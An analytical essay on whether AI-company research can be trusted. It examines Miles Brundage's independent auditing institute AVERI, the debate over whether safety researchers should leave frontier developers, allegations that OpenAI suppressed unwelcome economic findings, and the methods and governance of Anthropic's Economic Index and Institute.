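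Its main publication so far is a long paper on how such audits could work, which Brundage wrote with more than 30 co-authors. The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 resembles the limited outside testing that developers already commission, and Level 4 would be thorough enough to support an international treaty. The higher levels would require much more access to a company's private information than outsiders usually get.

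In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes BenchRisk, a method by his AVERI colleague Sean McGregor for rating the quality of AI benchmarks. An auditor could apply it to a company's internal tests and vouch for their quality without publishing the company's data. AVERI staff also helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one.

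In 2024, OpenAI offered to support Brundage's new venture with funding, API credits (free use of a developer's models) and early access to models. It promised not to review his publications. Brundage hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. His auditing institute, AVERI, decided to accept credits but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have all offered credits. Credits are still worth money, but with five possible suppliers, no single company could do much damage by withdrawing them.

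AVERI's funding comes from foundations, investors and individuals, including Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. No donor provides a majority. The AI Underwriting Company, which is also a donor, insures AI and writes standards for it, so it stands to gain if audits become common. Some current and former employees of frontier developers have also donated, but no executives have. Brundage told Kahn that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and would like more accountability. They may also own shares in the companies that AVERI wants auditors to examine.

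Other nonprofits set different limits on industry funding. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, refuses donations from big technology companies and from any company trying to build AGI. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* caps funding from developers at 10% of the research group's revenue, including money from charities that act on a developer's behalf. FAR.AI also reserves the right to publish anything that is not confidential, apart from findings that would be dangerous to release. AVERI's rule on cash is stricter than FAR.AI's and looser than the Future of Life Institute's.

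AVERI has given Brundage most of the independence he wanted. No developer reviews his papers or pays his salary. He can also write about other subjects on his own blog. IFP's profile *Miles Brundage* lists a fellowship at that think tank and advisory work for the research group Epoch AI and the RAND Corporation. As he predicted, some readers may still suspect that a former OpenAI manager is too kind to the industry.

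He has less independence over data. By AVERI's definition, an audit needs "deep, secure access to non-public information", which in most cases only the company can grant. A company that disliked the results of one pilot audit could decline the next. Brundage wants legal protection for auditors who report unwelcome findings, which would help with retaliation in court but would not by itself give them access. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) presents AVERI's case for auditing whole companies instead of single models, which would require even more access. Auditors also face technical limits, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

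AVERI also starts out in favor of audits. Brundage calls the case for them a "no-brainer", and he said in 2024 that he would mix research with advocacy. AVERI's work on how to audit a company securely can still be good research. Readers have more reason to be careful with anything it publishes on whether audits are worth their cost, because a negative answer would undermine the institute's purpose.

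### Whether policy research belongs outside companies

Brundage argued that some policy research is better done outside companies, and that this is probably less often true of safety and security work. He still wanted people inside OpenAI to push for good policy positions, and he also wanted there to be independent safety researchers.

Brundage did not explain the difference in detail, but his reasons for leaving suggest an argument. A policy paper has to persuade officials, so it loses much of its value if they distrust the author, as they might when the paper is about regulating the author's employer. Making a model harder to misuse is useful whether or not anyone trusts the engineer who did it. Safety engineers also need access to the model itself, while policy researchers can often work from public documents.

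There are important exceptions. Brundage's own teams did policy work that outsiders could not have done, because only OpenAI could give red teamers access to its unreleased models or publish its system cards. Much safety work also produces claims, such as that a model is safe enough to release, which the public must take on trust if nobody outside the developer can check them.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that politicians are unlikely to restrain the companies while nobody outside can see what the most advanced systems do. Brundage thought in 2024 that outsiders could see enough to justify urgency, but Benton wants them to be able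 to check on particular companies, which takes far more information.

Whether research is better done inside or outside a company depends more on who has to rely on it than on its field. Work that outsiders have to believe benefits from being done, or at least checked, outside the company, while work that the company has to use benefits from being done inside. Brundage's generalisation is probably right as a rule of thumb, because most policy research is meant to convince outsiders and most safety engineering has to work in a product. It is less helpful for economic research based on usage data, which has to convince outsiders but also needs the company's records.

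Employees can sometimes negotiate more freedom to write publicly. Carlsmith agreed terms for this before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. Anthropic has to approve anything specifically about his work there. He can write what he likes on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He said that he would have a strong reason to leave if this arrangement did not work. The terms are generous for a philosopher who writes about AI in general, but they would give little freedom to an in-house economist whose papers are nearly all about work done at the company.

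### Bengio's call to leave and the case for staying

Two years after Brundage left OpenAI, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went much further by calling on safety-minded staff to resign. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. Each company says it must win the race because only it will behave responsibly, and American companies make the same argument about beating China. Bengio rejects both arguments because he thinks no company or country is prepared to safely build the AI they are racing to develop. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time.

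Bengio says he does not judge those who stay, and accepts that they have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in their decision, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, but he writes that it lacks time "and people like you".

Bengio admits that he played down the dangers of AI for years because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. He was mainly a university professor at the time, so a researcher who leaves a company can still be biased in favour of the technology.

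A year earlier, Carlsmith had argued for staying at an AI company, or in his case joining one. He shares much of Bengio's alarm. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks that in a wiser world no company, including Anthropic, would be allowed to build superintelligence yet. But he thinks frontier developers can do some useful things better than anyone else, such as setting an example in how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. He also argues that the main benefit of a pause in AI development would be time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that research, and some of it is easier to do inside an AI company. He adds that one person's work at a company may do good even if the company does more harm than good overall.

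Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argues instead that several competitors do not want to slow down and would be pleased if Anthropic stopped, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious researchers. He says a company that stays in the race can develop cheap safety measures that the others might copy.

Carlsmith also has a stake, since he decided to accept Anthropic shares. He publicly explained his reasons, which included donations and his own financial security, and said he might give the shares up later. Commenters on his post disagreed about whether he should have accepted them. One thought that someone who evaluates a model's safety should not stand to lose a fortune if the result is bad. Another replied that a warning may be more persuasive inside the company when it would also cost the speaker money, but that outsiders find it hard to tell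 what is in a company's interest, so a speaker addressing them is better off having no stake.

The disagreement is largely about what happens to the work when someone leaves. According to Benton, many safety researchers fear that less conscientious people would replace them. Bengio hopes that those who leave will do more good elsewhere. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. When Brundage left OpenAI, he gained the freedom to publish, but the company broke up his team and Campbell could no longer find a place for policy research there.

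## The dispute over OpenAI's economic research team

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. OpenAI replied that it had expanded the team's work. The team was part of Brundage's AGI Readiness group until October 2024. It had published papers before then, so readers can compare what OpenAI released before and after the alleged change.

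### "GPTs are GPTs"

*A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models* (2022), an early paper, proposed ways to measure the effects of Codex, an OpenAI model that could then solve 28.8% of a set of programming problems, and invited outside researchers to help. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) published *GPTs are GPTs*. The first "GPTs" in the title stands for generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and the second stands for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Pamela Mishkin, who later led the economic research team, was one of the four authors.

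"GPTs are GPTs" used a US government database that lists the tasks in each of about 1,000 occupations. For each task, raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality. If the model alone could do this, the task counted as directly exposed. If doing so would also require new software built on the model, such as a tool that searches a firm's own documents, the task counted as indirectly exposed. People who had already reviewed the output of OpenAI's models did one set of ratings, and GPT-4 did another.

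Leaving aside an adjustment for how central each task is to the job, an occupation's exposure is:

exposure = (directly exposed tasks + w × indirectly exposed tasks) / all tasks

The weight w is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much of the extra software one assumes gets built. A job with ten tasks, two of them directly exposed and four indirectly, has an exposure of 20% if nobody builds the software (w = 0), 40% at the middle setting (w = 0.5) and 60% if somebody builds all of it (w = 1).

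In the headline estimates, which use the middle setting, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Based on the human ratings, the share of workers in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed was 3% with no extra software and 49% with all of it. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed. The estimates have no timeline and do not distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them.

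*GPTs are GPTs* is the usual example of the frank research that OpenAI used to publish. Its estimate that a fifth of workers could see half their tasks change is awkward for a company that wants light regulation. In the week of a product launch, it is also excellent advertising, because employers can learn from it how much the product might do. There is no public record of how OpenAI's executives felt about the paper, so calling it unwelcome is an inference from the company's interests, which the paper could both help and hurt. Its later use was less welcome for the company's image, since the Stanford economists who found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations took their main ranking of occupations from it.

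### The study of ChatGPT use

The team's best-known later work is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper released in September 2025. Its seven authors included Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist; Tom Cunningham and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI; and David Deming of Harvard. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details from the messages, and a language model then sorted them by topic and purpose, so no researcher read them. The researchers also linked usage to public information on employment for about 130,000 users, inside a secure system that released only group totals.

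By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, equal to roughly 10% of the world's adults. Usage was growing fastest in poorer countries, and an early gap between men and women had closed. Practical advice, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and personal reflection and relationships for 1.9%. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%, although the number of work messages also increased.

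Most of these findings were good news for OpenAI. Its product was popular and spreading to new groups, and the low figure for relationships was reassuring when critics worried about people's attachment to chatbots. OpenAI also published the falling share of work messages, which was less helpful to a company selling to businesses.

The study was unlikely to find bad news about jobs, though, because it covered only consumer accounts. It left out business accounts and the programming interface that firms use to build AI into their operations. If a company had replaced its support staff with an OpenAI model, the sample would not have included any of that model's work. The paper discloses this restriction, which is sensible for a study of consumers, but the paper cannot count as evidence that OpenAI publishes unwelcome findings about employment.

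### The reporting line to global affairs

OpenAI (2024) announced Chatterji's appointment as its first chief economist on 22 October 2024. He had coordinated the Biden White House's semiconductor programme and was a professor at Duke University. The announcement listed growth, job creation, the effects of building AI infrastructure and long-term labour market trends as research subjects. It mentioned the "challenges" of adoption but not job losses, and said the work would also help OpenAI serve developers and businesses. In a later interview, iCapital's *The Bridge Ep 018, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI*, Chatterji recalled asking for a job description and being told to write it himself. He set up three groups to study the future of work, business adoption of AI, and what he calls the AGI economy. He had inherited Mishkin's economists from Brundage's group, though the interviewer credited him with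 building the team from scratch.

According to WIRED's sources, Chatterji reports to Lehane, the head of global affairs. OpenAI's website weakly supports this. The company filed the announcement of Chatterji's appointment under "Global Affairs", along with an economic research report as recently as September 2026. However, website categories don't necessarily show who reports to whom, and the next month OpenAI filed a release of the team's data under "Research".

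Who a research team reports to can change what it publishes, even if nobody orders a different result. The executive in charge usually has a say in budgets, promotions and which projects come first. Researchers learn which papers the executive mentions in meetings and which ones draw more questions. It is a problem if unwelcome drafts get more questions than others, but researchers will find this hard to object to because each question may be reasonable.

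Suppose a team writes ten drafts with welcome results and ten with unwelcome ones, all equally sound. Each draft goes through three rounds of comments. Each round stops 10% of the remaining welcome drafts and 30% of the remaining unwelcome ones, because reviewers want more checks on unwelcome results. About seven welcome drafts survive (10 × 0.9³) and about three unwelcome ones (10 × 0.7³). About two thirds of the published papers are then favourable, although only half the drafts were. This can happen without anyone changing a number or banning a paper, and every reviewer could honestly deny having suppressed anything.

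The Bundesbank's low estimates for a policy its leaders opposed fit this mechanism, though its researchers may simply have shared their leaders' views. There is also a good case for putting economists close to the policy staff, since the executives who talk to governments then hear from people who know the evidence. Chatterji can presumably resist pressure more easily than a junior colleague with no other job, because he is on leave from Duke.

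### What WIRED reported

Four people familiar with the matter told WIRED anonymously that, over the previous year, OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic harms, such as job displacement, and had favoured positive findings. They said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team. WIRED named only one, Cunningham, who left in September 2025, the month the ChatGPT study came out.

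Cunningham sent colleagues a farewell message. The eWeek article *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* relays WIRED's account that the message described a tension between serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. WIRED attributed this description to its sources and did not print the full message. Cunningham declined to comment.

Cunningham was in a good position to notice a change. According to his résumé, he joined OpenAI as a data scientist in 2023 and began working on the economics of AI in mid-2024, a few months before Chatterji arrived. He had also spent years as a researcher at Meta and Twitter, so he was familiar with company research. But the four sources may not be independent. Former colleagues talk to one another, and people who had all read the same farewell message might describe the problem in the same terms.

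The accusations grew stronger as other outlets repeated the story. Landymore's headline, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, goes well beyond a tension between research and advocacy. eWeek wrote of OpenAI "censoring" its own research. DigiconAsia's *Economist's real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) mentions scaled-back studies of vulnerable jobs, which is closer to what the sources alleged. None of these accounts adds a new witness, so the four articles about the dispute amount to one piece of reporting.

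The claim that OpenAI favoured positive findings remains an allegation. Nobody has publicly named a paper that OpenAI suppressed or produced a draft whose conclusions it changed. Cunningham's departure is documented, as is management's response to the concerns, a copy of which WIRED obtained. The allegation deserves some weight because Brundage had complained under his own name a year earlier about how hard it was to publish, though he did not say that OpenAI favoured positive findings.

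### OpenAI's answer

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo after Cunningham left. He wrote that he was not against talking about hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI is both a research institution and "an actor in the world", and the leading such actor, because it releases the technology it studies to the public, and that others therefore expect it to take responsibility for the results. He thought OpenAI should "build the solutions" as well as raise the problems.

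This argument is stronger than it may sound to an academic. A university economist can publish an estimate that AI will eliminate a third of call centre jobs and move on to the next paper. If OpenAI publishes the same estimate, its customers, their employees and several governments will soon want to know what it intends to do. An alarming estimate from the company that sells the product may also move markets or speed up layoffs, because managers may treat it as inside information. A responsible company might spend a few months preparing retraining programmes or a policy proposal to publish with the estimate. A developer that kept announcing harms while selling the product that caused them would also deserve criticism.

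Some problems have no solution that a company can build. If researchers must wait for a remedy before they publish, they can immediately release a finding that AI saves teachers time, but they may have to hold back indefinitely a finding that young people cannot get a first job. Governments would then learn last about the problems that most need their help. Kwon's memo does not set such a condition, and there is no evidence that OpenAI formally applied one. Still, researchers who read the memo could easily conclude that a paper on job losses would be better received if it came with a solution.

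An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED in a statement that the company had widened the scope of its economic research since hiring Chatterji. The spokesperson said the team's analysis helps the company, policymakers and the public understand how people use AI, including where benefits are emerging and where disruption may arise. The claim of wider scope is plausible, because the team now publishes far more often than it did in 2023. But a team can study more subjects each year and still have more trouble releasing unwelcome results, so the allegation could also be true.

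### Three departures

In October 2025, a month after leaving OpenAI, Cunningham published his notes from a conference as *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025). He did not discuss why he had left. He called for more explicit forecasts of how powerful AI would affect wages, employment and asset prices, and complained that most academic forecasts assume AI will stop improving. He knew of only two concrete economic forecasts that allow for AGI, and in both, wages eventually collapse. He suggested, among other things, paying a couple of dozen graduate students to write five-page forecasts, with prizes for the best.

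The notes also list the ChatGPT study among several projects that collect data without much theory about what the data should show. Cunningham thinks this is a weakness of the whole field, including its academics, and not just of OpenAI. It is still relevant to the company because a team can describe usage accurately for years without forecasting wages, and a paper that forecasts wages is probably harder to get approved by a global affairs department.

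Cunningham now works at the evaluator METR. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) introduced a paper that he and eight other economists had written on how AI might speed up AI research itself. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on AI economics, they estimated that the returns to using AI in research were rising but still too low for progress to accelerate by itself. Cunningham is now free to forecast what he likes, but he and his colleagues had to ask AI developers to release more data on computing power and staff numbers so that they could improve their model.

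Hitzig left in February 2026 and explained why in an essay for the New York Times. OpenAI had just begun to test adverts in ChatGPT, and Hitzig argued that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs because they did not think it was trying to sell them anything. She feared that the company would have growing incentives to exploit what users had confided, and that it had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, though she did not object to adverts as such. The Intelligence Horizon's *Zoë Hitzig Left OpenAI. Here’s What She Told Us Weeks Before* summarises the essay as a criticism of OpenAI's corporate incentives.

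Hitzig's departure is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI blocked research, although commentators could easily cite it as such. She has since joined the Anthropic Institute and is due to become an assistant professor, according to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy's *Zoë Hitzig*. Her essay explains why she left OpenAI but not why she joined another developer. Presumably she does not think all in-house research is hopeless.

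Mishkin left in May 2026, after more than four years of economic work at the company. Tiku reports that Mishkin had pushed OpenAI to share internal data on how people use ChatGPT, but does not link her departure to a dispute over publication. Mishkin's public criticism concerns the limits of those data, which she also had to explain to officials at a summit in India in February. These limits are a serious problem for a team whose main advantage is its access to chat records, and publishing more freely would not remove them.

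### What the team published afterwards

OpenAI's economists have kept publishing on jobs since WIRED's story. In April 2026, they estimated that 18% of US jobs were at "relatively higher risk" of elimination in the near term, and that even among these, reorganisation or growth was more likely than outright losses. Morningstar presented this as "just" 18%, a rebuttal of gloomier forecasts, though the same figure could be reported as nearly one US job in five. In the introduction, Chatterji wrote that exposure to AI is "too blunt a measure" to predict which jobs will face disruption soon. That is fair, and *GPTs are GPTs* had already warned against reading exposure as a forecast of layoffs. But it is also a convenient point for OpenAI to stress now that outsiders use the measure to document falling employment.

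Chatterji's own remarks are mostly reassuring but acknowledge the other side. At a European Central Bank forum in June, he said that jobs data contradicted the common fear of AI unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*. In the iCapital interview, he said that people starting their careers worried him most. He praised the Stanford payroll study as "really well done", while noting correctly that it cannot rule out every other explanation. His praise for the best-known paper containing bad news makes it unlikely that he was under orders to bury such findings.

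In July, Chatterji defended the team's speed in a post that Tiku quotes, writing that quick publication gets results to officials and managers "while the window for making decisions is still open". Economics journals often take years to publish a paper, and AI models change every few months, so a peer-reviewed study of ChatGPT may describe a product that no longer exists. But when results are published quickly, outsiders find the mistakes after the headlines have appeared. When OpenAI published a paper in 2026 on the shift from chatbots to coding agents, the Windfall Trust objected to its main measure of output, which counts the text a model processes. Agents use more text for each request, so the count can rise without any more work getting done. The paper also treated OpenAI's own staff, 98% of whom had used the agent in the past month, as a preview of other workplaces, although few other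 employers have unlimited access and such enthusiastic staff.

Even fast publication would not disprove the accusation of selective release. A company could mislead readers and still be fast on average if it published welcome results within two weeks and took a year to publish the rest.

The team has at least become more open about its subjects and data. In an undated post, OpenAI's economists listed layoffs among the things they measure and said their role was to inform "but not overclaim". A new programme, the Economic Research Exchange, supports outside research projects (OpenAI, 2026). In October, OpenAI published *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) with downloadable figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Outsiders can now compare these with employment statistics and publish whatever they find. But the figures, like those in the 2025 study, cover only consumers.

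### How to tell selective release from editing

Every research group drops projects, for example because the data turn out to be poor, someone else publishes first, or the author leaves. Rejecting a weak paper is a normal part of editing, whether the paper is about job losses or productivity. Published papers and anonymous complaints cannot show whether OpenAI treats the two subjects alike, because nobody outside the company has seen the unpublished papers.

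The most useful evidence would be a list of every study the team started, including the ones it dropped. The team would need to open each entry when a researcher first asks for data, before anyone knows the result. The entry would then record the first finding, the decision to keep or drop the study, who made it and why. Someone outside the company could check the list in confidence, so OpenAI would not have to make commercial secrets public.

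Counting the studies on even a complete list might not settle the matter. Suppose OpenAI had dropped six of ten studies with unwelcome results and three of ten with welcome ones. If the results had played no part in the decisions, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction nearly one time in five. A small team would need many years to accumulate enough studies for a convincing comparison.

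The checker would therefore have to read the drafts and the reviewers' comments. Two papers would be enough to show a double standard if reviewers demanded a second dataset for one on layoffs but accepted a single survey for one on time saved. Dates would also help, because a list of published papers would include an unwelcome paper even if it spent ten months in review and came out after the relevant vote in Congress.

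OpenAI could avoid much of this investigation by approving studies before the results exist. Managers would review the question, data and method, then commit to publishing the results unless they exposed personal or security-sensitive information. Some academic journals already accept papers this way. Executives could still prevent a paper on layoffs by never approving the study, but a record of rejected proposals would show whether they had.

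## Anthropic's Economic Index and the Anthropic Institute

Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index since February 2025 with tables anyone can download, which makes some of its economic research unusually easy to check. Its economists now belong to the Anthropic Institute, which has promised to report candidly on what it learns.

### How conversations become statistics

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Economic Index's method. The study used one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude in December 2024 and January 2025 to see which tasks people bring to it. Like OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, it left out business accounts and the API.

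Claude then labels each conversation, so people do not have to read it. Anthropic introduced the labelling system in *Clio* (2024) and compared it to Google Trends, because it shows patterns across many users without showing anyone's messages.

To link conversations to jobs, the team used O*NET, the government database of occupational tasks that *GPTs are GPTs* also used. Its nearly 20,000 tasks were too many to compare with every conversation, so the team arranged them in a tree. Claude chose the broad branch that fit best, then a narrower one within it, and so on down to a single task. A request to fix a Python script might go from computing to software development to a task about correcting errors in programs. The team could then add up the conversations by occupation. To protect privacy, they dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five users.

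Claude also sorts each conversation into one of five patterns. Two count as automation, in which the user either hands over the whole task or keeps reporting results back, such as error messages, until Claude has finished it. The other three count as augmentation, in which Claude assists the user by refining a piece of work with them, helping them learn something, or checking work they have already done. In the first edition, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation.

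These labels describe conversations, which can differ considerably from users' jobs. Someone who asks about nutrition may be a dietitian or may just want to eat better, and Handa and colleagues point out that instructions for a basic omelette do not indicate culinary expertise. The researchers also cannot see whether the user pastes Claude's answer into a report, checks it or ignores it. Some results reflect Claude's behavior more than users' work. Active listening was the second most common skill, probably because Claude habitually rephrases what users tell it.

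The line between automation and augmentation is hard to draw. Handa and colleagues count a user who asks for a marketing strategy and then for concrete metrics as an example of augmentation. In the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) counts a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual as an example of automation. Most people would probably put the two in the same category, so a small difference in how Claude applies the definitions could move the split by several points. Learning also counts as augmentation, even if the user would otherwise have paid a tutor.

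### Figures from the 2026 editions

According to PPC Land, augmentation accounted for 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer product, in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025. But Anthropic (2026) reported in its March edition that coding work was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where users are far more likely to hand over whole tasks. The 53% figure therefore leaves out much of the most automated work, although automation in the API also fell sharply over those months.

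In the same edition, Anthropic reported that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in the first edition. This share is cumulative, so it can only rise. Anthropic also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, or about 4 points after adjusting for task, model, country and other differences. Anthropic used Claude to rate whether conversations had succeeded, so the gap may partly reflect experienced users learning to write in ways that Claude rates highly.

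In the June edition, the latest, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous ones and began to classify what each conversation produces. In chat and Cowork, an agent for office work, 93% of conversations produced what it calls an artifact, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). The 93% does not measure how useful the results were, since even a plain explanation counts. The Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) nevertheless described it as the share of conversations "producing useful outcomes". Anthropic had not claimed this, but its choice of what to count determines which numbers journalists can misread in its favour.

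Users delegated much more to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, than to chat or Cowork. The typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. A shift toward this kind of delegation could matter a great deal for jobs, but the main text of the June edition has no overall split between automation and augmentation to compare with February's 53%.

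Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage. One in ten thought they would likely lose their job within a year, and over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own prospects. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative. About 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. The survey also excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the period, so it missed anyone who had lost work to AI and did not use Claude.

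### The institute and its agenda

Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026, days after suing the US government for designating it a supply-chain risk. The institute merged the economics team with the Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use AI, and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what the models can do. Field reported in The Verge that the institute started with about 30 people (*Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*).

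Jack Clark, a co-founder who had run the company's public policy work for more than five years, leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit. Sarah Heck took over the Public Policy team, which is now separate. The research began before this separation, and the first Index paper lists Clark, Heck and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as authors, though not as core contributors. Companies often list executives who supported a project, so this does not show that any of them altered the findings. But all three had a large stake in the results and presumably saw them before publication.

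In May, Anthropic (2026) published the institute's research agenda. It covers AI's economic effects, new threats and how society can withstand them, how AI changes the people and institutions that use it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The answers to some of the questions could cost Anthropic money. One is whether AI companies could slow adoption in particular industries, much as central banks use interest rates to restrain inflation. The agenda leaves out other awkward questions. Anthropic wants to know how the concentration of AI among the firms that use it affects their mark-ups, but the agenda has no matching question about the few companies that sell it.

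Anthropic argues that good research on AI's effects, like good safety research, needs close contact with the most advanced systems. This is true of part of the agenda. Only Anthropic can measure in detail how much AI has sped up its own work, and it has promised to publish more about this. But the agenda also includes studying how people have lived where paid work was scarce or optional, which doesn't require a frontier model.

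The company also promised to publish Index data in more detail and more often, so that the institute could give early warning of disruption. In mid-November, Anthropic's web page for the Index still listed its last update as 26 June, although the company had published other economic studies since, including the one on its own workforce.

Anthropic also expects the institute to influence the company's decisions. Hitzig's job there, for example, is to connect the economic research to model training. Such influence might do more good than any paper, but it also makes impartiality harder, as Brundage found at OpenAI.

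### Who could stop a paper

Anthropic's launch announcement, its May agenda and its descriptions of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, contain no rule that would stop managers from delaying, changing or blocking a paper. An internal rule may exist, but researchers would find it hard to appeal in public to a rule the public has never seen. Carlsmith's terms show that the company requires approval for at least some writing, whereas FAR.AI has stated publicly that it has the right to publish.

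Field asked Clark what would happen if the institute's results made Anthropic look bad. Clark answered that the founders have similar values about disclosure, that he and Amodei had agreed the week before on the importance of transparency, and that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. This legal form allows directors to weigh the public good against profit but does not oblige them to publish anything. Anthropic has written that it created the Trust partly because the form does not make directors directly accountable to the public.

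Shared values may well protect research while the same people are in charge, but they may offer less protection as new shareholders arrive. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Public investors may be less patient with research that hurts sales.

Managers could also delay research by giving the institute too little computing power. Clark told Field that Anthropic divides most of its computing power each week according to "what seems most important" and had reserved no fixed share for the institute. He did not expect this to cause conflicts.

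The Long-Term Benefit Trust offers some protection. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic and can appoint and remove directors, eventually a majority of the board. The Trust helped develop the institute's agenda, and Anthropic expects the institute's work to increasingly inform the Trust. Anthropic says that one trustee, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, will advise on the economic research. The trustees also comment publicly in the closing commentary they contribute to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

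The trustees' power over publication is indirect, however. If managers suppressed a paper, the trustees would have to find out and then persuade the board or replace some of its members. Anthropic does not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions, and its descriptions of the Trust mention no right to see every study the institute begins. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

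### Research that sells trust

Clark also gave a commercial reason for the research when Field asked whether Anthropic was worried about paying for long-term research while its dispute with the government threatened its revenue. Clark said that "people tend to buy trust", that much of the institute's research would help businesses trust the company, and that Anthropic saw its safety work as "a profit center".

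Anthropic has a stronger commercial incentive to be accurate in research on how its product behaves, which customers can check, than in research on how the product affects people who never bought it. A bank that buys Claude because of a report on its security will eventually notice if the report was wrong, and may cancel the contract. But the bank loses nothing if Anthropic is wrong about youth unemployment, and years may pass before anyone can prove the mistake.

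A company that markets itself as trustworthy also has reason to publish some bad news, because readers would stop believing researchers who only found good news. But it can choose bad news that does it little harm. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), for example, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring at companies that use Claude. This is worrying for graduates looking for work but unlikely to deter employers from buying Claude.

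### Job-loss warnings and regulatory capture

While critics of OpenAI's economic research accuse the company of hiding bad news about jobs, Anthropic's critics accuse it of exaggerating the dangers of AI. In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. That October, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks was responding to an essay by Clark on the dangers of AI in general, but the accusation could apply to any alarming claim from the company, including research from the institute that Clark now runs.

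Amodei replied that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers. He added that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim that this law would crush start-ups, but it does not settle the broader accusation, because rules can also favour one large developer over another. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, thinks a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal AI law, which would have overridden much state law, was not clearly better than passing nothing. A single national law would spare Anthropic and other developers the cost of following many different state laws, so the draft is weak evidence that Anthropic planned to gain an advantage over its competitors. Amodei may also sincerely believe a warning that helps his company.

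Barrios and colleagues found that using company data reduced trust in a paper less when the result went against the company's industry. It is hard to say whether findings about jobs go against Anthropic's industry, because a forecast of large job losses may invite regulation but also helps to sell Claude. A gloomy finding is good evidence of independence only if Anthropic would have preferred to hide it, which outsiders cannot tell.

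Anthropic would have more reason to hide a finding that AI makes little difference. Suppose its economists complete nine studies, of which three find that AI destroys many jobs, three find large benefits for workers, and three find almost no effect. If the company withholds two of the studies that found almost no effect, six of the seven published studies report large effects, compared with six of the nine completed. A reader who checked whether the company favoured good news over bad would find three studies of each and miss the bias against findings of little effect.

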